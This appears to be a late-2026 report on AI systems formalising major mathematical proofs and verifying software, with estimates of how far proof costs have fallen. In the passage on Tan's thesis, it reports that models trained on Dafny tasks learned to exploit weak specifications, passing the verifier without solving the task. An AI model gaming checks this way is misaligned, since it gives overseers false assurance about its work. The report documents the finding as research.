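In October 2026 Axiom Math formalised the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is the complete list of finite simple groups, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result was 43.1 million lines of Lean.

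People seem to have done more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint of the whole proof.

Most of the mistakes in the published proof were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 larger discrepancies. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains. A system that could only translate the published proof would have got stuck there. The formal proof takes another route, so either the agents or Axiom's mathematicians had to do some new mathematics. Engineers' arguments that a system is safe probably contain similar gaps, and formalising the arguments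 would reveal them.

### New theorems

Formalising a known proof, such as Wiles's, is different from finding a new one because the theorem is known to be true and the proof shows which intermediate results lead to it. A team can therefore divide up the work from the start. When a problem is open, nobody knows which intermediate results will help, and a team can work for months on a plan that fails.

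Lean can help find a proof as well as check the finished one. According to Anthropic, Claude often formalises a new result while still looking for the proof, and seems to use the finished parts to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result in November.

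On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from many parts of mathematics. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. So at most about two in five papers came with a formal proof of their main result. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have caught a mistake like that in any proof it checked.

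The Riemann hypothesis took much more human work. It sets a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number. The exact claim is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Anthropic had already described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a partial result as a by-product.

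On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the work, starting in an easier mathematical setting and later moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge spent months working with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

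Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. One of these checkers was itself formally verified, and Breitner (2026) describes its development in *Riemann con leche*.

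Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Line count is therefore a poor measure of how hard a theorem was to prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records the checks on both versions and is writing a guide for human readers. The guide's 265-page draft still leaves thirteen steps of the argument as unproved assumptions.

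Some mathematicians find machine verification unsatisfying because they want to know why a theorem is true. In the Proofs and Prompts essay, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. Someone deciding whether to connect a controller to the power grid mainly needs to know that the theorem is true. The Riemann proof is encouraging for that purpose, because people confirmed within a day that an argument far too long for anyone to read was correct.

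On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, meaning that the number of operations for an *n*-by-*n* table is at most a polynomial, a fixed power of *n* such as *n*^3. The conjecture implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents that quickly.

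Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a large table takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, where *c* is some positive constant (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial *n*^*k*, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)^(1/3) eventually exceeds *k*/*c*. OpenAI obtained a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The Lean versions have 73,000 and 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026).

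| Theorem | Lean proof released | Earlier proof | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 129 pages | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | about 15,000 pages | 43.1 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | none | 17 million, then 76,000 |
| VP ≠ VNP | November 2026 | none | 73,000 (Anthropic); 440,000 (OpenAI) |

A related open question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are quick to check also has a quick way to find them. Finding a formal proof is a typical example of such a problem. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Most experts believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no prover can quickly find every reasonably short proof. That limit doesn't rule out guaranteed-safe AI,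 because engineers who can't get a proof for one design can try another that is easier to verify.

### What a safety problem may lack

All of these theorems had precise statements before the agents began. Mathlib already contained statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, and experts had checked the Riemann statement carefully. Once the proofs passed Lean's checks, there was little room to dispute the results. A limit on grid voltage can be stated almost as precisely, but there is not yet a way to do the same for a requirement that an assistant never manipulate its users.

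The theorems also use settled definitions, though someone may still have to translate them into Lean. Mathlib lacks most of the 26 exceptional groups, so Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in TauCeti, a library that AI agents write and review while people control its roadmap. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who has carefully checked those definitions. But mathematicians agreed long ago on what these groups are, so anyone checking the Lean code can compare it with the literature. No one could check a formal definition of manipulation this way, because manipulation has no agreed definition.

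The agents could also draw on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that covers most undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn. Most engineering fields have no comparable library, but that matters less than it did in 2024 because agents can now write libraries themselves. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how the company turned a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into 16 million lines of reusable Lean. Agents could probably do the same for textbooks on power systems. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a badly run effort to formalise everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. In a library for safety proofs, a wrong definition of voltage could undermine every guarantee that relied on it.

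Even with a good library, a theorem about a new grid controller would be new, so there would be no published proof to follow. Proving it would probably take far less ingenuity than proving the Riemann hypothesis, because much of the work would be long but routine reasoning about equations that engineers already understand. OpenAI's October results suggest that models can often find new proofs within hours when the statement is clear.

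## Does skill at mathematics carry over to proving software correct?

Much of the skill carries over. AI systems that prove hard theorems can now also prove facts about ordinary software, including compiled programs whose developers never planned for a proof. But this ability came later than skill at mathematics, and most of the proofs so far show only that a program won't crash, which is much less than showing that it does its job. Guaranteed-safe AI needs proof of both. Because a grid controller is a program, for example, a proof that it keeps the voltage up has to cover its code.

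### How a proof about a program works

Take a program that adds up the *n* numbers in a list `a`, whose entries have positions 0 to *n* − 1:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

In a language such as C, a mistake in the loop could make the program read past the end of the list, into memory that might hold a password. Tests can rule this out for particular lists. To rule it out for every list, a prover needs an invariant, which is a fact that is true each time the loop starts another pass. For this loop, the invariant can be "`i` is between 0 and *n*". It is true at the start, when `i` is 0. If it is true at the start of a pass, and the loop continues because `i` is less than *n*, then reading `a[i]` is safe and adding 1 leaves `i` no greater than *n*. By induction, the invariant holds on every pass.

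This invariant does not constrain the value of `total`, so the proof would still be valid if the programmer had typed `total - a[i]` instead of `total + a[i]`. Proving that the program computes the sum requires a stronger invariant, that `total` equals the sum of the first `i` entries. Even that can fail, because an unsigned number in C has a fixed size and wraps around to zero when it gets too large, so the theorem also needs an assumption about how big the entries are.

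None of these steps needs a clever idea. A proof in mathematics may depend on one deep idea, while a proof about a program usually consists of many small arguments like this one, with a new invariant to find for most loops. *lf-lean*, from Theorem, a start-up that builds AI for verifying programs, describes other differences. Proofs about software use more brute-force case analysis, and the parts of a program are less cleanly separated than the parts of a mathematical theory. A mathematician can use a lemma without caring about its proof, but one function in a program may change memory that another function relies on.

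Software verification also has fewer ready-made lemmas. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified by hand in Isabelle. The theorem is a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, the usual form for a statement about a program. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, then Q is true afterwards. Here C swaps two of the access permissions that seL4 manages, and the theorem is that the swap leaves no pointer to an object that doesn't exist. The human proof has only three steps, but it uses a lemma from seL4's own library and a tactic that works backwards through a program, and training on Mathlib would not have exposed a model to either.

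Training on verified software is harder too, because there is so little of it. seL4, one of the largest projects, has about 20,000 theorems and lemmas. Mathlib has hundreds of thousands, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026).

### Results from early 2026

He and colleagues gave the seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two of the leading models of late 2025, with web search turned off. Neither model found a proof, even after several rounds of corrections based on Isabelle's error messages, though both recognised where the theorem came from and chose some of the right tactics. They misused the special tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist. The test covered only one theorem, and the models reasoned for only about a minute. An agent that could search seL4's files would be less likely to invent lemmas.

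The system that He and colleagues built did much better with far smaller models, of around 1.7 billion or 7 billion parameters. They split existing seL4 proofs into single steps and trained a model to predict the next step from the current goal. During a search, Isabelle runs each suggested step, and other programs repair faulty steps and discard goals for which they can find a counterexample. If the search stalls, an older automated prover tries to finish the proof. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. Language models trained earlier for the same benchmark had proved 88 of 1,077 theorems, or about 8 per cent.

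Two newer benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, consist of small programming tasks with specifications in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several AI systems on the proof part of these tasks. The table covers only entries that passed a check for errors in the benchmark, and it includes only a small part of CLEVER.

| System | CLEVER proofs | VERINA proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 32 of 32 | 159 of 183 |
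| Claude Code | 31 of 32 | 136 of 183 |
| Aristotle | 28 of 32 | 132 of 183 |
| Kimina-Prover | 7 of 32 | 34 of 183 |

Kimina-Prover, which had solved 80.7 per cent of miniF2F, solved 19 per cent of the VERINA entries, so its training on competition mathematics carried over badly. Claude Code is a general-purpose programming agent, and Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code with better tools for searching Lean's libraries and planning proofs informally. Aristotle, which Harmonic first built for olympiad problems, did almost as well as Claude Code, so a system designed for mathematics can transfer fairly well.

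Writing a program and proving it correct is harder than proving facts about an existing program. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports results for the combined task on the CLEVER benchmark. An older system using Claude 3.7 solved 8.7 per cent of the problems, while Claude 4.5 Opus solved 62.1 per cent, with 16 agents taking up to 32 turns each. The older system had only ten minutes per problem, so better models account for only part of the difference. Some failures were also due to flawed benchmark problems. In VERINA, another benchmark, most of the models proved that no program could meet 12 of the specifications.

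Tan's master's thesis (MIT, May 2026) shows how much the software around a model matters. Tan kept the same model but added a program that splits a proof into smaller goals and revises failed attempts. On a pilot set from VeriCoding, another benchmark of verified programming, the success rate rose from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent. On VERINA, the method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results were still weak on Dalek-Bench, which Tan built from a real project to verify a cryptography library. Its proofs have to fit into a whole repository of code, much as proofs about seL4 do.

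Tan also trained open models to write verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but part of what the models learned was to exploit weak specifications, satisfying the verifier without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work, training raised the rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

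Developers have since replaced most of the models behind these figures, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, but CLEVER and VERINA contain only small tasks. Larger projects are better evidence because they involve code that depends on other code.

### Translating a textbook

Theorem's lf-lean project, published in February 2026, was an early success with code of this kind. AI agents translated *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on reasoning about programs, from Rocq into Lean. More than nine in ten of the book's 1,276 statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. Each translation came with a proof that it was equivalent to the original.

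The method uses a program called rocq-dove:

1. rocq-dove reads the original Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean version.
3. Another program converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one language.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two are equivalent.
5. rocq-dove checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions.

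rocq-dove counts two types of data as equivalent if a program can convert each into the other and back without changing anything, and if the two match in structure, part by part. Without the second condition, all true statements would be equivalent, and "true" would count as a translation of "my compiler is correct".

The agents translated 1,237 statements, or 97 per cent, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem's estimate is that specialists would have needed about three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs. Nobody did the work by hand to test that estimate, and the 15 hours don't include the time it took to build rocq-dove.

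The models could translate statements only in pieces. When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, the number of successes fell by about two-thirds with each extra dependency, and it never succeeded with more than nine. Theorem solved this by giving the model the parts the proof assistant had already accepted, so it had to translate only the new one. The Fermat project later overcame a similar problem by giving its agents a shared graph of theorems.

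lf-lean also avoided one of the hardest parts of verification, because the original code served as the specification. The same approach could work whenever a new program should behave exactly like an old one, for example when engineers rewrite a trusted grid controller to make it faster. Someone would still have to specify what the first controller should do.

### From tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem found another source of specifications in tests that developers had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes.

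A fuzz test needs a small program, called an entry point, that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. If the library reads image files, the entry point tries to open the bytes as an image, and the library should reject invalid images without crashing. So by writing the entry point, the developers had in effect already stated a property that should hold for every input, though fuzzing could check it on only a sample of inputs.

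Anthropic and Theorem converted these tests into theorems automatically. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a mistake such as reading past the end of a list. An assertion is a check that the programmer wrote into the code to stop the program if something has gone wrong. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

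The theorems are about compiled programs, which are the instructions a processor executes. A compiler can introduce errors that a proof about the source code would not rule out. To reason about the instructions, Claude used a mathematical model of the Linux operating system's services and of a RISC-V processor, which has a fairly simple, open design. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, this model is the world model, and the specification is that the program exits normally.

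OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for a program with 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. The total is about 14 times the length of the Fermat proof, but it consists of separate proofs for 239 entry points, and much of each proof is routine.

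Claude couldn't prove that a program was safe if it wasn't, so failed attempts exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for it, and attackers often use such errors to take over a computer. Where Claude had to fix a library before completing the proof, the guarantee covers only the fixed version, so it doesn't protect people who still run the old one.

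The guarantee also doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once or load shared code while running, hardware that malfunctions, or functions that no chosen entry point calls. And the compiled code is for RISC-V, while most laptops and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what may be the first published proof to cover a complete Linux process running a compiled 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. Experts guided the AI models in that project, whose aim is to make the method reusable for other programs.

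Even so, the study is strong evidence that skill at theorem proving carries over to software. It used existing libraries rather than programs designed to be easy to verify, and Claude proved the same kind of property for all 123.

### Beyond crashes

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the progress but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with that label can still have bugs. For example, a grid controller might disconnect the wrong substation without making any memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails.

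Assertions can narrow the gap. For example, a test might compress data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. Proving that the assertion never fails shows something about whether the library does its job, as well as whether it is safe. The value of such a proof depends on what the developers thought to assert.

Anthropic and Theorem also proved some results about correct behaviour. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. The project also produced an interpreter, a program that runs code, for part of the Python language, along with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. To check that it matched CPython, the program most people use to run Python code, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in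 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

Andrews and Zhang (2026) needed this comparison because Python has no precise written definition. In practice, "Python" means whatever CPython does, as their paper *Formalizing CPython* points out. They had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, it calculates 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, for 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy also reproduces what happens when numbers become too large for C, since such cases often contain unnoticed bugs.

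Agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of CPython, had passed, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect the copies to the C code. If a copy differs from the original on an untested input, a theorem proved about the copy could be false of Python.

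Another proof can close that gap. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on Monad, a blockchain with a rule about reserve balances that is meant to ensure accounts can pay their fees. Engineers first modelled the rule in Rocq, and within a few weeks they found a bug in the design, before anyone had written the code. They later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to their model, so their proofs about the model also applied to the function.

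The most ambitious proofs of correct behaviour are for libsignal, the library that carries out encryption for the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify it. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification. Like Anthropic and Theorem, the researchers worked on compiled code, in this case for the 64-bit Arm processors found in most phones.

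They proved the properties that users of a secure messenger care about, such as forward secrecy (an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes private again after the attacker loses access). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that a reviewer has to trust, or roughly one line for every 250 lines of proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues released this work in November 2026, only six months after Tan's weak results on code from a cryptography library that Signal uses.

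Agents also need less expert help than they did. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as its project manager. The prover agents in the Signal project worked without one, although people still guided the specifications.

The most useful skills of general-purpose agents seem to have carried over from mathematics to software. Agents can look up an unfamiliar lemma, learn from a proof assistant's errors and divide a large job into parts. These skills especially suit long, routine proofs, since an agent can keep working through thousands of similar cases. They help less with deciding what to prove. Absence of crashes is the property most often proved so far, partly because a crash means much the same thing in every program, so one method could supply specifications for 123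 libraries. Correct behaviour differs from program to program, though the zlib proof could rely on a published standard, and cryptographers had already spent years defining what makes a protocol secure.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an engineer at Anthropic had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's own software tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but argue that it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specification and modelling. For the ordinary code in a grid controller, such as the part that reads sensors and sends commands, engineers could probably write both the specification and the model. If a neural network chooses the commands, its learned behaviour needs a separate proof.

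## How far has the cost of a proof fallen?

In projects that compared AI with hand verification, the developers themselves estimated that AI cut human effort by a factor of between about four and 350. The computing can still cost from a few dollars for a small theorem to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a very large one. The total cost of verifying a system tends to fall less than the cost of finding the proof, because someone still has to write the specification, check the result and redo the work when the system changes.

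### The cost before AI

The usual baseline is seL4, an operating system core that people verified by hand. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction*, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. If a person-year costs $200,000 with overheads, the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C.

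Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that everything seL4's C code can do is correct according to its specification, which also rules out many common security holes. Their team estimated that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for this kind of software. It was still cheaper than the full certification that the most safety-critical software goes through.

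The other common baseline is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that the proof took six person-years, which would be $1.2 million at the same rate. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's website. seL4 and CompCert were both among the first projects of their kind, so a second attempt at either would probably have cost less. The seL4 team thought it could repeat its proof in eight person-years instead of 20.

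### What the Fermat proof would cost today

The research model that generated the Fermat project's six billion output tokens has no list price. Its nearest equivalent, Claude Fable 5.1, costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output alone would have cost 6,000 × $50 = $300,000.

Agents also have to read. At every step, an agent goes back over its instructions, its files and its earlier work, and most of this text comes from a cache, which is a store of text that the model has already processed. Reading from the cache is cheap per token, but the volume is so large that it makes up most of the cost of agentic work, as Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, reports from Anthropic's announcement of that model. If *T* is the number of tokens written, *w* the price of writing a token, *c* the price of reading one from the cache and *r* the number of tokens read for each one written,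 then

cost = *T* × (*w* + *r* × *c*).

Anthropic hasn't published *r* for the Fermat project. The estimates below assume that *r* was 200, as it would be if an agent read 100,000 tokens of context for every 500 it wrote.

Prices have since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a newer, more capable model at $40 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $20, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as matching Fable 5.1 on most work.

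| Model | Writing, per million tokens | Cache reading, per million tokens | Fermat proof | One verified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $50 | $0.25 | $600,000 | $28,000 |
| Fable 5.2 | $40 | $0.20 | $480,000 | $22,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $0.20 | $360,000 | $17,000 |

The Fermat proof would now cost roughly $400,000, or about $13 for each of its 30,300 theorems. The estimate leaves out text that the agents read for the first time, the computers that ran Lean, the salaries of the people involved and probably the failed early attempts. It also assumes that Opus 5.5 would need no more tokens than the research model did. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which customers wait for their results, but that would hardly suit agents that need Lean's response before their next step.

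Formalising a smaller theorem takes far fewer resources. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

### What one verified program would cost

The last column of the table gives the estimated cost of verifying one of the 239 entry points that Anthropic and Theorem verified. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, but not the number of tokens used. The Fermat project used 6 billion tokens for 13 million lines, or about 460 tokens per line. At that rate, 600,000 lines would take 277 million tokens, which would cost about $22,000 with Fable 5.2.

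This estimate is much less certain than the one for Fermat. Many of the 600,000 lines are routine, and a model could write a short program to generate some of them, so the real cost may be far lower. It could also be higher if Claude spent a lot of time on proofs that failed because the program had a bug.

To compare the result with seL4, suppose a line of C compiles to about five instructions. The program would then have about 3,600 lines, and its proof would cost around $6 per line, compared with $460 for seL4. But the cheaper proof shows only that the program doesn't crash, while seL4's proof shows that the code follows a detailed specification. Proving that much about the smaller program would cost more than $6 per line.

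Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* gives a cost for a more ambitious proof. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, used OpenAI's Codex agent to build a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The agent worked for over 1,700 hours, which would have cost about $150,000 at list prices, an eighth of the $1.2 million estimated above for CompCert. However, the Solidity compiler is an early version that nobody has audited, its formal description of the language is incomplete, and Paradigm expects the verification may have subtle gaps.

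### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would have taken 1,300 person-years and cost $260 million, so a price of $480,000 would be about 540 times cheaper. But AI agents write much longer proofs than people do. If someone could shorten the Fermat proof as much as Sernau and colleagues shortened the Riemann proof, it would have about 57,000 lines. People working at seL4's pace could write those in under six person-years for about $1.1 million, which would make the AI proof only about two times cheaper.

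Neither figure is a realistic estimate. The same kind of theorem can take one line if a tactic proves it, or hundreds if an agent spells out every case, so line count is a poor measure of effort. Token count is better because it includes the reasoning and failed attempts as well as the finished proof, and dollars are better still when models differ in price.

*please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines verification burden as the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it. If an agent spends 100 tokens on the program and 1,000 on the proof, the burden is 10. The ratio matters because AI has made programming cheaper too. If both costs fall equally fast, developers will still find proofs expensive relative to the code.

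### Savings on real projects

Comparing an AI-assisted project with an estimate of the same work done by hand avoids the problem of counting lines, but the estimates usually come from people who want the method to succeed. Slides from Lean (2026) describe verifying the borrow checker for Move, another blockchain language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that stops a program from using data unsafely. The work took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it, a speedup of four to five times. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a 7,800-line compiler proof that took about 96 hours instead of several months.

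Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a larger saving. Philipp supervised an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a language with an automatic verifier, which proved 49,280 conditions about the code. Supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand would have, but the proofs missed several critical defects. Theorem reports the largest saving, a 350-fold speed-up, for lf-lean, the translation of a textbook from Rocq into Lean.

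These projects used different models and proved different things, so the spread has several causes. One is how much work was left for people. In lf-lean, very little was left because nobody had to write a specification.

### What happens when only the proof gets cheaper

The cost of verifying a system has four parts: writing the specification and world model, finding the proof, checking it, and redoing the work when the system changes. Suppose verifying a grid controller by hand would cost $4 million, including $3.6 million for finding proofs. If finding proofs becomes 100 times cheaper, that part falls to $36,000. The other $400,000 is unchanged, so the total falls to $436,000, about a ninth of the original. Even if finding proofs cost nothing, the total would still be $400,000, a tenth of the original.

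Computer designers call this rule Amdahl's law. If finding proofs makes up a share *p* of the total cost and becomes *s* times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of cost spent finding proofs | Proofs 10 times cheaper | Proofs 100 times cheaper | Proofs free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times cheaper | 2.0 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |
| 90% | 5.3 times cheaper | 9.2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |
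| 99% | 9.2 times cheaper | 50 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |

Nobody has measured the proof's share of the cost of a guaranteed-safe AI system. For ordinary software, the proof was probably most of the cost, since Kleppmann considers writing a specification far easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand. The proof's share is probably also high for a grid controller, but very low for a general-purpose assistant.

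The tenfold limit applies only if the other costs stay the same, and AI can reduce some of them. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of CLEVER's small programming tasks. On larger systems, people still have to read what the AI wrote. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to get through the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs, and a better prover would not shorten that.

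Keeping a proof up to date as the system changes can cost more than the original proof. If engineers update a controller every month and each repair to the proof takes 5 per cent of the original effort, the repairs will exceed the original cost in less than two years. For a proof as expensive as seL4's, they would cost $2.4 million a year. A utility might then put off useful updates or let the guarantee lapse. AI helps a lot with repairs because most consist of finding proofs again, often with only small differences. An update that adds a feature may also need a new specification, which takes longer.

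### Larger systems

The size of a system may matter more than the price of each proof. Klein and colleagues studied how the size of seL4's specifications related to the size of its code and proofs. Drawing on such data, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes that the effort may grow with the square of the amount of code, because a larger program has more parts that can affect each other. Rounding seL4 to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, the effort for *n* lines would be

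20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years.

By this formula, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times faster, it would still take 200. The Linux kernel, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without AI. If proofs took 100 times less work, the same number of person-years would be enough to verify a program only ten times as long.

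The formula is a rough guess based on very little data, mostly from seL4, whose parts are unusually entangled. Programs with cleaner boundaries may scale better, since agents can prove each part separately and then rely on the result. The essay expected AI to speed up verification by only three to ten times over the next few years, but Philipp and Theorem have already reported larger speedups. It also suggested zlib, which has 55,000 lines, as one target for a major, sustained effort. By October 2026, Claude had proved that the Linux kernel's much smaller version of zlib follows its published standard.

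For guaranteed-safe AI, these estimates favour a small controller with a narrow job. Engineers could also verify less by putting a small, verified program between a large system and the equipment. Klein and colleagues describe an unmanned helicopter that used seL4 to separate its critical software from an ordinary Linux system. Testers with full control of the Linux system could not break out and interfere with the rest.

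### Checking millions of lines

Checking a proof costs far less than finding it, but the largest proofs are now too big for ordinary computers to check. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine. He writes on his blog, Xena, that he succeeded only after Anthropic let him use a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If such a machine rents for $5 an hour, a day of use costs $120, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars for finding the proof.

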